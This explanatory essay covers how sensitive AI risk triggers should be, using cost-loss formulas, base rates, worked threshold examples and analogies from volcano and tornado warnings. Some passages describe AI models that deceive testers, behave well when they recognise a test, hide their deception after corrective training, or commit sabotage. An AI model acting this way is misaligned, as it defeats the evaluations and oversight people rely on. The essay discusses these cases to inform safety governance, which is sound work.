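# How sensitive AI risk triggers should be when false alarms are costly and missed warnings may be catastrophic

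## What a risk trigger is and the two ways it can be wrong

A risk trigger is a rule, set in advance, for how to respond to a certain kind of evidence about an AI system. Companies that build the most capable AI models use these rules to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards or should be released later and, in extreme cases, when to stop training. The strongest precautions are too burdensome to apply to every model, and nobody can predict years ahead which model will need them.

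OpenAI has a trigger for biological knowledge. It tests a model by asking for the sensitive information that someone would need at five stages of making a biological weapon, including troubleshooting the laboratory work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it could give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of misuse. OpenAI (2026) still calls this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that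 have followed.

The example has the four parts that any trigger needs. The signal is the evidence, here a set of test scores. The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the trigger fires, and OpenAI picks an "indicative" score for each automated test beforehand. The response is the added protection. The fourth part is the decision-maker. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and can either decide whether the model has reached the High level or order a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. Top management then accepts or rejects the group's advice, so a score above the threshold does not bind anyone by itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic concedes there that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will settle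 whether a model has passed a threshold, and a vaguer signal makes a trigger depend more on the decision-maker's judgment.

Developers don't measure the harm itself beforehand, so whichever signal they choose introduces some error. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three signals: training compute, risk estimates and model capabilities. Anyone can calculate training compute, even before training starts, but it tracks danger poorly, and they would use it only to pick out models for closer study. Decision-makers want risk estimates, such as the added chance that a terrorist acquires a biological weapon, but these are still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and use risk estimates to help decide which capabilities should count.

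### If-then commitments

Most triggers in use take the form of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set it out in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. The developer promises that if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, the developer will have specified safeguards ready, and will delay the model's release or further development for as long as it needs to prepare them. Karnofsky calls the specified capability a tripwire.

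In the primer's worked example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined attacker from extracting the advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

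People can agree to such a rule while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who expects the capability next year also expects the safeguards to take effect then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the rule to require little more than some testing. The agreement holds only as long as both sides can tell whether the rule's condition has been met.

Only some dangers warrant a tripwire. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and for precautions that are hard to put in place. If a precaution is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without an elaborate rule. So when a trigger is worth writing, a false alarm would lead a developer to take a difficult precaution unnecessarily.

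Tests for a tripwire can err in both directions. A model that fails a test might have passed with better prompting, further training or more tools. A model that passes may have memorised similar problems and be of little use on a new one. Most tests are also easier than the real task, so a failure is reassuring but a pass is weak evidence of danger. Karnofsky proposes adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the tripwire capability, because it could succeed in a controlled setting without being dangerous in the world. Karnofsky would still have the developer treat the danger as a strong possibility, since no harder test would remain.

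### Four outcomes in two worlds

A trigger can fire when the danger is absent (a false alarm) or fail to fire when the danger is present (a missed warning, or miss). The danger from biological knowledge depends mostly on what a particular model can do and who has access to it. The danger from AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes also depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Ordinary methods of training, testing and monitoring are enough to align advanced AI in an easy world but fail in a hard one.

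There are also triggers for this second kind of danger. When an AI system has wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the system will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. This requirement may be a formality or a vital safeguard, depending on the developer's circumstances.

| | Easy world (danger absent) | Hard world (danger present) |
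|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | False alarm. The developer loses money and time, users wait for a useful model, and the next warning may carry less weight. | Correct alarm. The developer pays the same costs and gets protection for them, provided that the response is strong enough. |
| **Trigger stays silent** | Correct silence. Only the price of the testing is lost. | Missed warning. Everything that the response would have saved is lost, which may be a catastrophe. |

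People affected by a false alarm, such as a customer who had to wait or a team that missed a launch, can say how it hurt them, but a miss may go unnoticed until the harm occurs.

Suppose a developer adopts the rule that if a model deceives its testers in more than a set share of trials, training stops for three months while staff correct the behaviour. If ordinary corrective training would have removed the deception anyway, the halt achieves almost nothing and gives competitors without the rule three months to move ahead. But if the deception is hard to remove, corrective training may only teach the model to hide it better, and three months is a short time to find a remedy that nobody yet has. The most dangerous models might never trigger the rule, because they behave well whenever they recognise a test.

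Two critics can agree on every test result and still disagree about the trigger, one calling it wasteful because of its false alarms and the other calling it too weak because of the warnings it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so reducing both requires a better test.

Nobody knows beforehand which critic is right, because the early evidence fits both views. A well-aligned model would behave well, but so would a badly aligned one that is still too weak to do harm or is capable enough to hide its aims. Deception that testers catch may be an ordinary fault that developers will fix, or the visible part of a problem that their methods cannot fix. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommendation on sabotage, because it says AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Capabilities are easier to test than aims,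 but the Carnegie Endowment primer holds that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability. Anthropic (2026), which has adopted safeguards on the basis of inconclusive tests, found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected.

### Why a good test for a rare danger gives mostly false alarms

Two measures of false alarms have similar names but can have very different values. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the trigger fires. The false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false.

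Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test catches 9 of them but also fires on 99 of the 990 harmless models, so its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Its false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that are false, is 92 percent (99 of 108). The ratio is much higher than the rate because the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous, is low. There are so many harmless models that even 10 percent of them far outnumber the dangerous ones.

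| Dangerous models in 1,000 | Dangerous models caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms among all alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10% | 99 of 108 | 92% |
| 10 | 9 | about 1% | 10 of 19 | 53% |
| 500 | 450 | 10% | 50 of 500 | 10% |

A test with a tenth of the false-alarm rate still gives more false alarms than correct ones. If half of the models are dangerous, nine in ten of the original test's alarms are correct. OpenAI wants tests with high recall, the share of dangerous cases that a test catches, and high precision, the share of alarms that are correct (100 percent minus the false-alarm ratio). With 10 dangerous models in 1,000, a precision of 90 percent would allow one false alarm among the 990 harmless models.

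Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) report that 76 percent of tornado warnings in the United States in 2003 were false alarms, and that the National Weather Service hoped to reduce this to 70 percent by 2010. They call the figure a false alarm "rate", but it is a ratio because it is a share of warnings. The mix-up is common enough that a *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) in the journal *Weather and Forecasting* is titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?" A reader who took 76 percent for the rate would wrongly think that forecasters issued warnings on about three out of four occasions when no tornado occurred.

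A high false alarm ratio does not show that a trigger is badly set. CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, advises in a guide to judging forecasts that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences. The cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding after many false alarms, is a separate matter, and Barnes and colleagues question the usual assumption that it occurs.

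Weather forecasters see many storms, so they can learn how often storms produce tornadoes by counting. AI developers can't learn the base rate of misalignment this way, because none has 1,000 advanced models to count and the difficulty of alignment is common to all of them. If alignment is easy, nearly every alarm about misalignment is false, however good the test, whereas if it is hard, most alarms about sufficiently capable systems are right. Someone who predicts that most such alarms will be false is therefore stating a belief about how hard alignment is, not a property of the test.

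### Premature alarms and correct warnings of small risks

An alarm is premature if the danger it signals is absent from the present model but appears in a later one. For example, a test might fire on a model that cannot help a novice build a weapon, a year before the release of one that can. The cost of the safeguards during that year is wasted, but a premature alarm, unlike a plain false alarm, leaves the developer with working safeguards when the dangerous model arrives.

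Developers produce premature alarms on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a "buffer", in which the response begins when tests suggest that a tripwire capability is near, before it is clearly present. In its first policy, which the primer quotes, Anthropic planned to test its models each time the effective computing power used to train them had grown fourfold. The tests were set to fire about a sixfold increase short of the level of real concern, so that a model could not pass that level between two tests. If the scheme worked as intended, a model that had just triggered the alarm would still be slightly below that level.

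At first, a premature alarm looks the same as a false one, since the trigger fired and nothing happened. We can tell which it was only by seeing whether a later model is dangerous. Anyone who raised a false alarm can therefore keep claiming indefinitely that it was just too early. That claim can be refuted only if it includes a date or level of capability by which the danger should have appeared.

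A warning about an unlikely danger can be correct even if the danger never appears, so a single uneventful outcome is almost no evidence of whether the estimate was good. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An engineer who finds that a part fails a hundred times as often is right to raise the alarm, even though the part may well never cause an accident.

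The same holds for the test that caught 9 dangerous models and gave 99 false alarms. An alarm from it raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12. A developer that declares "this model is dangerous" at every alarm will be wrong 11 times out of 12. If it instead reports a 1 in 12 chance and adds safeguards for that reason, what it tells the public will be true, even though the safeguards will be unnecessary in 11 cases out of 12.

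## Computing a threshold from probabilities and costs

Whether a 1 in 12 chance of danger justifies extra safeguards depends on what they cost and how much harm they would prevent. Weather forecasters compare the two with the cost-loss model. For example, a fruit grower can pay C to protect a crop from frost, or pay nothing and lose L if frost comes. If the protection always works, it is worth buying whenever the probability of frost exceeds C/L, the cost-loss ratio. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, and advise the user to adopt it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

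A response to a dangerous AI system may prevent only part of the loss, so the model needs one more quantity: e, the share of the loss that the response prevents. Write q for the probability of danger, given all the evidence so far. A developer that does nothing expects to lose qL. A developer that responds pays C for certain and still expects to lose q(1 − e)L. Responding is cheaper on average when C + q(1 − e)L is less than qL, which simplifies to:

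q > C / (eL)

Suppose that a disaster would cost 100 times as much as the response (C = 1, L = 100) and that the response would prevent half of the loss (e = 0.5). The developer should then respond whenever the probability of danger is above 2 percent. If the response prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would be 10 percent. If it prevented a hundredth or less, responding would never save more than it cost, even if the danger were certain.

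A weak response calls for a less sensitive trigger, even though it leaves people in more danger, because firing the trigger reduces only the harm that the response can prevent. The remaining danger is the same whether or not the trigger fires, so reducing it requires a better response.

The rule compares average losses, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1. Someone who considers the disaster worse than that, because nobody could recover from it, can raise L.

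### From a probability to a test score

Developers observe test results, not probabilities of danger, so they have to translate the rule into a threshold on the evidence. They can do this using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a result is when the danger is present than when it is absent. An alarm from the earlier test, which fired on 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test, 1 to 99, by 9 gives odds of 1 to 11, which is the 1 in 12 chance above.

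In terms of odds, the rule says to respond when the odds of danger are higher than C to (eL − C). Dividing by the odds before the test gives the threshold on the evidence. Writing p for the prior probability, meaning the probability of danger before the test, the developer should respond when:

likelihood ratio > [C / (eL − C)] × [(1 − p) / p]

The left-hand bracket is the cost of a needless response divided by the net saving from a needed one. The right-hand bracket is the prior odds against danger. The developer should demand more evidence when responses are expensive or the danger is unlikely, and less when a response could prevent large losses.

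*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. In one example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator should allow release only after a test result that is at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

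### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is in a hard world, and the values above apply (C = 1, L = 100, e = 0.5). It tests its model's behavior, and higher scores are more worrying. In each world, scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 in an easy world and 1.5 in a hard one, so the two curves overlap a good deal.

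The developer already has reason to respond before running any test, because the prior probability of 10 percent is well above the 2 percent threshold. The test can change the decision only if its result brings the probability below 2 percent. The formula gives a likelihood ratio of 1/49 × 9, or about 0.18, so the developer should respond unless the score is more than five times as likely in an easy world as in a hard one.

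For these two curves, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of exp(1.5x − 1.125). Setting this equal to 0.18 gives a threshold of about −0.38, which is below the average score in an easy world. The trigger fires in about 65 percent of easy worlds and misses about 3 percent of hard ones. In 1,000 repetitions, it would fire correctly 97 times and falsely 583 times, so about six in seven alarms would be false. An engineer who saw only that record would probably want to raise the threshold, but doing so would make the expected result worse.

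An alarm raises the probability of a hard world only from 10 percent to 14 percent. If the trigger doesn't fire, the probability falls to 0.9 percent, so most of the information from this trigger comes when there is no alarm.

The example allows a comparison with the two policies that need no test:

| Policy | Cost of responding | Loss despite responding | Loss without a response | Total expected cost |
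|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always respond | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Respond when the score exceeds −0.38 | 0.68 | 4.85 | 0.30 | about 5.8 |

The trigger is far better than doing nothing but barely better than always responding. Compared with always responding, it saves about 0.32 by skipping some responses and loses about 0.15 through missed warnings. Palmer and Richardson suggest measuring a forecast's value against benchmarks instead of in money, with a perfect forecast as the upper bound. A perfect test would reduce the expected cost to 5.1, because the developer would respond only in hard worlds. The real test achieves about a fifth of the saving a perfect test would offer over always responding.

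Even the perfect test leaves most of the cost in place, because the response prevents only half of the loss. If the developer instead improved the response to prevent 60 percent of the loss, always responding would cost 5.0. In this example, that modest improvement is worth slightly more than the perfect test.

### What changes the threshold

Each row below changes one number in the example. The "gap" is the difference between the average scores in the two worlds, and a larger gap means a better test.

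| Case | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost with the trigger | Cost of the better fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 10%, L = 100, gap = 1.5) | −0.38 | 65% | 3% | 5.83 | 6.00 (always respond) |
| p = 1% | 1.22 | 11% | 39% | 0.81 | 1.00 (never respond) |
| p = 2% | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 1.46 | 2.00 (either) |
| p = 50% | −1.84 | 97% | 0.04% | 25.99 | 26.00 (always respond) |
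| L = 10 | 1.29 | 10% | 42% | 0.86 | 1.00 (never respond) |
| L = 1,000 | −1.93 | 97% | 0.03% | 50.99 | 51.00 (always respond) |
| Gap = 0.5 | −3.14 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 6.00 | 6.00 (always respond) |
| Gap = 3 | 0.94 | 17% | 2% | 5.35 | 6.00 (always respond) |

A weak test adds little to a fixed policy. With a gap of 0.5, the best threshold is so low that the trigger fires almost every time. A trigger that fires in 97 percent of easy worlds is effectively a permanent precaution, so the developer might as well respond without testing. The same happens with a good test when the danger is very likely or very costly, because hardly any score is reassuring enough to justify doing nothing.

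Among the prior probabilities in the table, the test saves the most at 2 percent. At that probability, always responding and never responding have the same expected cost, so without a test the developer has no reason to prefer either policy. The further the prior is from 2 percent, the stronger the evidence must be to justify departing from the better policy.

The better test (gap = 3) has a higher threshold than the original but misses fewer hard worlds. We therefore cannot tell whether setting a high threshold is careless without knowing how good the test is.

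All these figures assume that the developer knows how the scores would look in a hard world, which may be the example's weakest assumption. Suppose that in one hard world in ten the model recognises the test and scores as a model in an easy world would. The miss rate at the threshold of −0.38 doubles to about 6 percent, and the expected cost rises to 5.99. This small chance of deception removes nearly all of the threshold's advantage over always responding. Kaur likewise warns that measuring a test on a reference model with a known dangerous ability will make the test look better than it is if the model under examination can tell it is being tested.

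### How much reassurance a clean result gives

In the worked example, the developer can decide not to respond only after a result that is more than five times as likely in an easy world. Kaur's calculations show how hard it can be to get such a result from a fixed list of test questions. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a safe model would give a harmful answer once in 2,000 prompts and an unsafe one once in 1,000, a perfect record on all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Starting from 10 percent, the probability that the model is unsafe falls only to about 8 percent, which is still four times the threshold for responding.

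Rarer harms require a longer list of prompts. Suppose the safe model errs half as often as the unsafe one. For the example's likelihood ratio of 0.18, Kaur's formula then requires a perfect record on about 340 prompts if the unsafe model errs once in 100, about 3,400 if it errs once in 1,000, and about 34,000 if it errs once in 10,000. The prompts must also be roughly independent, but many are paraphrases of one another, so a list of 3,400 contains less evidence than its length suggests.

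Tests that better distinguish unsafe models from safe ones provide the same evidence with less testing. Kaur imagines a team of attackers whose whole campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign would lower the developer's estimate of the probability that its model is unsafe from 10 percent to 1.2 percent, low enough to justify not responding. If the team would instead succeed against 85 percent of safe models, the same failure would lower the estimate only to about 7 percent. Kaur therefore objects to reporting how often attacks succeed without also reporting how often they would succeed against an acceptably safe model.

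### When people disagree about the odds

The prior probability of a hard world is the most disputed number in the calculation, and test scores cannot provide it. Suppose a developer puts it at 1 percent, a critic puts it at 50 percent, and they agree about everything else. The developer's best threshold is then 1.22 and the critic's is −1.84. In an easy world, about 86 percent of scores fall between these two values, so the two would usually recommend opposite actions for the same score, even though both applied the rule correctly.

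In a forum post, Peter Barnett examines the cost of such mistakes about the odds by modeling a building with a sprinkler system. The sprinklers turn on when a reading, such as smoke concentration, passes a threshold. Running them costs T, and an unchecked fire costs D. Barnett assumes that the sprinklers prevent all the damage, so the formula above, with e = 1, gives the best threshold. For given distributions of readings, that threshold depends only on the prior probability of fire and the ratio of D to T.

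Barnett then compares an owner who knows the true odds of fire with one who believes they are 20 times lower or 20 times higher. The model covers fires that cost between 1 and 100,000 times as much as running the sprinklers, and odds from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Underestimating the odds can lead to much larger losses than overestimating them, especially when a fire is very unlikely but would be very bad. Barnett also finds that a low threshold is a good plan when readings with and without a fire overlap heavily. An early version of the model counted an averted fire twice, as a gain and as an avoided loss. Barnett corrected this after a reader objected, and the conclusions did not change.

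The worked example shows the same asymmetry. If the developer underestimates the odds of a hard world twentyfold, it sets the threshold at 1.62, misses more than half of hard worlds and has an expected cost 2.0 higher than necessary. Overestimating the odds twentyfold adds only 0.16. Underestimating is worse because the developer risks the whole preventable loss, whereas overestimating can at most make it respond every time, which wastes no more than the cost of the response.

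This result depends on the disaster's probability and cost. If the disaster cost only 10 times as much as the response and had a prior probability of 1 percent, overestimating the odds twentyfold would again add 0.16, but underestimating them twentyfold would add only about 0.001. The developer should almost never respond in that case, so believing the danger even less likely changes little. Barnett's result therefore supports sensitive triggers only for unlikely dangers whose expected preventable loss is large compared with the cost of the response.

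A developer that cannot settle on one prior can test thresholds against several. If the critic's 50 percent is right, the developer's threshold of 1.22 adds 9.1 to the expected cost. If the developer's 1 percent is right, the critic's threshold adds 0.66. The threshold of −0.38, which suits a prior of 10 percent, adds about 0.6 if the critic is right and 0.4 if the developer is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal version of this approach, called robust decision making, which planners for climate and disaster risk use to test their options against many plausible futures. The paper adds that the method's suitability for advanced AI remains largely untested.

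### When the loss has no upper limit

As L grows, C/(eL), the probability at which a response becomes worthwhile, shrinks towards zero. If L is infinite, any response that might prevent some of the loss is worth any finite cost, however improbable the danger. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on AI systems that hand difficult tasks to someone else, states that a detector must move "toward paranoia" as the stakes rise. It treats the threshold as an economic quantity that designers must be able to change when the costs change. But the formula sets no minimum threshold above zero.

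This problem can arise quickly when the possible loss is human extinction. If L is a million times the cost of the response and e is 0.5, the rule justifies responding to any danger more likely than 1 in 500,000. Nobody can estimate the difficulty of alignment that precisely, so the trigger would fire whatever the test showed. The rule would also justify further responses on equally weak evidence.

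A response to a catastrophic danger may carry catastrophic risks of its own, and these limit how sensitive an enormous L can make the trigger. A developer that halts its work might, for example, leave the lead to a more careless competitor. Suppose the response brings a 0.5 percent chance of an additional loss as large as L, whether or not the original danger is real. This raises the expected cost of the response from 1 to 1 + 0.005L. In the worked example, the probability of danger at which the developer should respond rises from 2 percent to 3 percent. However large L becomes, this threshold never falls below 1 percent, whereas it would approach zero if the response were perfectly safe.

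That argument limits the effect of an unbounded L but makes the answer depend on another small probability that is hard to estimate. It also works in the opposite direction if the response reduces other risks, for instance by giving staff time to find faults the test does not cover. The cost of responding should include all such effects. A developer that leaves them out because they are uncertain in effect treats them as zero.

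### A fixed cap on missed warnings

A developer that prefers to avoid both the disputed prior and the disputed loss can use the approach that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced to statistics in 1933. The developer chooses the highest miss rate it will accept, then looks for the rule with the fewest false alarms that stays within that rate. The best rule is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Kaur uses a similar standard to calculate how many prompts would keep the chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe model below 5 percent. For a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, about 3,000 prompts are needed. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of wrongly certifying that model is 59 percent.

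In the worked example, a 5 percent cap on misses puts the threshold at about −0.14 and produces false alarms in 56 percent of easy worlds. A 1 percent cap puts it at about −0.83 and produces false alarms in 80 percent. The expected costs are 5.85 and 5.87, close to the best threshold's 5.83. So a cap can do well even if nobody agrees on p or L. Outsiders can also check a cap more easily than they can check a developer's beliefs, at least if they have dangerous reference models to test.

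But a cap still implies a judgment about how probable a hard world is. With these costs, the cost-loss rule would recommend a 5 percent cap to someone who put that probability at 7 percent, and a 1 percent cap to someone who put it at 18 percent. If the true probability were 1 percent, the 5 percent cap would cost 1.09, more than never responding. A developer that chooses a cap because it sounds strict may be adopting a prior it would reject if someone stated it openly.

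A low miss rate also doesn't guarantee that a system that passes is safe. Under the 5 percent cap, the probability of danger when the trigger doesn't fire is 1.2 percent if the prior is 10 percent, but about 10 percent if the prior is 50 percent. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses this probability, called the false omission rate, which is the share of dangerous cases among those that a filter lets through. It suits a filter for harmful prompts because the operator can label a large sample of past prompts and count the dangerous ones. Nobody has such a sample for the alignment of advanced AI, so checking whether a trigger meets a cap on the false omission rate would require the disputed prior.

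### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The 2 percent in the worked example is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. Koessler and colleagues call this kind of limit a risk threshold, as opposed to a capability threshold. A risk threshold can come from a cost-loss calculation or from another source, such as the limits that other industries accept.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm itself. But since risk estimates are still unreliable, they recommend that companies set risk thresholds first and use them mainly to help set capability thresholds. In the worked example, the developer would use the 2 percent figure and its rough estimates to choose a score in advance, then act on that score instead of arguing about the probability of catastrophe each time. Koessler and colleagues expect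 risk thresholds to be used more directly if estimates of AI risk become more reliable, and they consider regulators the most legitimate body to define them.

Later work mostly supports this order but criticises how companies apply it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also favours relying mainly on capability thresholds, and says developers must agree on them while designing a test rather than debate them during it. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes a score can revise its estimate of p until the score no longer matters.

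Risk estimates are still not reliable enough to determine thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should be justified and should account for uncertainty, but they reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold. The methods they were asked about included cost-benefit analysis. They also said that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes it hard to tell when a developer has exceeded a risk threshold.

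Companies have often kept capability thresholds but dropped the calculation behind them. Ziosi and colleagues report that capability thresholds remain the usual practice and that many developers leave out safety margins for errors in testing. They argue that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when developers don't tie the threshold to a specific harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic 25 percent on defining its thresholds in numbers. Only the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research was precise, and Anthropic did not say how it would measure that acceleration.

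The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) has brought experts together to begin work on standard tiers of risk, so that outsiders can compare developers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of many linked events, to make thresholds for cyberattacks measurable and testable. This method is more promising for cyberattacks, which leave a record of past attempts, than for loss of control over AI, because Ziosi and colleagues note that relevant historical data are lacking there.

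Ziosi and colleagues also question the kind of calculation behind the cost-loss rule. They argue that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty and has difficulty accounting for harms that nobody can quantify. Their objection is a good reason not to treat −0.38 as a precise answer. It matters less when comparing policies, which often needs only rough numbers. With L at 100 and e at 0.5, always responding beats never responding if the estimated probability of danger is above 2 percent, so estimates of 5 percent and 40 percent lead to the same choice.

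European rules now require developers to do some of this work in advance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers compare their risk estimates with tiers they have already defined in terms of measurable capabilities. Each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it may not loosen that standard just before a release, when it knows how the model scored and what a delay would cost.

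## Estimating what each error costs

AI developers have published little about what their responses cost, how much loss a missed warning would cause, or how much of that loss a response would prevent. Volcanologists have better data, because eruptions recur, a closed ski field loses a roughly known sum each day, and past disasters left records of deaths and damage.

### Eruption warnings at five volcanoes

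In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) estimated what automatic warnings would have saved at five volcanoes. Every ten minutes, their models use seismic data to produce a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means an eruption within 48 hours is more likely. The team assumes that people leave the danger area when the score passes a threshold, and that this prevents every death.

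The team's measure, potential economic value (PEV), compares the cost of acting on the warnings with the cost of never acting:

PEV = 1 − (Cb + Lm) / L

Here C is the cost of a false alarm, b is the number of false alarms, m is the share of eruptions that the warnings miss, and L is the loss if nobody ever acts. Perfect warnings score 1, and never acting scores 0. Warnings that cost more than they save score below 0.

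| Volcano | What a false alarm interrupts | Cost of a false alarm per day | Loss from a miss | Eruptions tested | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari, New Zealand | Boat tours | $0.5 million | $20 million | 5 | 36% |
| Ontake, Japan | Hiking and ropeways | $1 million | $400 million | 1 | 90% |
| Ruapehu, New Zealand | Skiing | $0.5 million | $75 million | 2 | 46% |
| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | Life in nearby communities | $0.5 million | $30 million | 5 | 40% |
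| Bezymianny, Russia | Flights across the Pacific | $1 million | $250 million | 5 | 35–38% |

An eruption at Ontake killed 63 people in 2014. With a threshold of 0.8, the model would have caught it after 40 false alarms. At $1 million each, the false alarms cost $40 million, a tenth of the $400 million loss, so the warnings save 90 percent of the loss. It would have taken 400 false alarms to cancel the saving. But the 90 percent figure depends on a single eruption. If the model had missed it, the false alarms would have added $40 million to the loss.

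At Whakaari, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the 36 percent saving comes from a threshold of 0.6, which the team chose to be more cautious than the threshold that would have saved the most. Each false alarm adds a small cost, while the cost of never acting jumps when a missed eruption is disastrous. Over some periods the warnings cost more than doing nothing, so a high false-alarm rate makes economic sense only over the long term. Ruapehu's figure is more hypothetical, since neither of its two eruptions hurt anyone and the $75 million comes partly from a disaster in 1953.

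The dollar savings are less reliable than the percentages. Five missed eruptions at $20 million each would cost $100 million, yet the paper reports that warnings at Whakaari could have saved about $220 million, so that total must include larger losses than the ones listed. The paper also gives the cost of a false alarm at Whakaari per alarm in one passage and per day in another. If the cost is per day, a five-day closure costs five times as much as it would if the cost were per alarm.

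Putting a price on deaths adds more uncertainty. The 22 deaths at Whakaari amount to about $59 million using New Zealand's value of a life and $275 million using the American value. Ardid and colleagues varied their costs by several orders of magnitude and found that the warnings saved money across the plausible range. Because agencies can't know the best threshold until afterwards, they advise starting at about 0.65 to 0.70, where the warnings pay for themselves under the widest range of costs.

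They also chose figures that probably overstate the cost of false alarms and understate the cost of misses. That strengthens the case for having warnings at all, because the benefits exceed the costs even on unfavourable figures. But the same figures would be a poor basis for setting a threshold, because an inflated cost-loss ratio leads to too few alarms.

PEV compares warnings only with never acting, which is a weakness when it is applied to AI. This hardly matters at Whakaari, where closing the island permanently would cost more than $180 million a year at $0.5 million a day, so nobody would consider it on these figures. In the earlier worked example, however, the trigger would have a high PEV of 0.85, but always responding would score almost as high, at 0.82.

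### Why the best threshold was 0.89

In one passage, the study assumes that a fifth of missed eruptions at Whakaari cause a catastrophic loss of $20 million, so an average miss costs $4 million. If a false alarm costs $0.5 million, the cost-loss rule is to close the island whenever the probability of an eruption exceeds 12.5 percent. But the warnings were most valuable at a threshold of 0.89.

The gap may be even wider, because the paper's methods section describes the $20 million as already weighted for risk, which would put the cost-loss ratio at 2.5 percent. This reading seems more likely, since the deaths in 2019 would cost well over $20 million even at New Zealand's value for a life.

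The two numbers do not conflict, because 0.89 is a score, not a probability. The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict whether an eruption is coming, and the score is the share of trees that predict one. *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method, calls this output a "non-probability value".

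*Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of an eruption forecasting system for the Whakaari volcano. The team divided about nine years of seismic records into 6,453 overlapping windows, only 16 of which came just before an eruption. A decision tree trained on all of them could be right more than 99 percent of the time by always predicting no eruption. The team therefore trained each of 100 trees on the 16 pre-eruption windows and just 21 randomly chosen quiet ones. As a result, eruptions followed 43 percent of the windows each tree learned from, compared with 0.25 percent of the windows in the full record.

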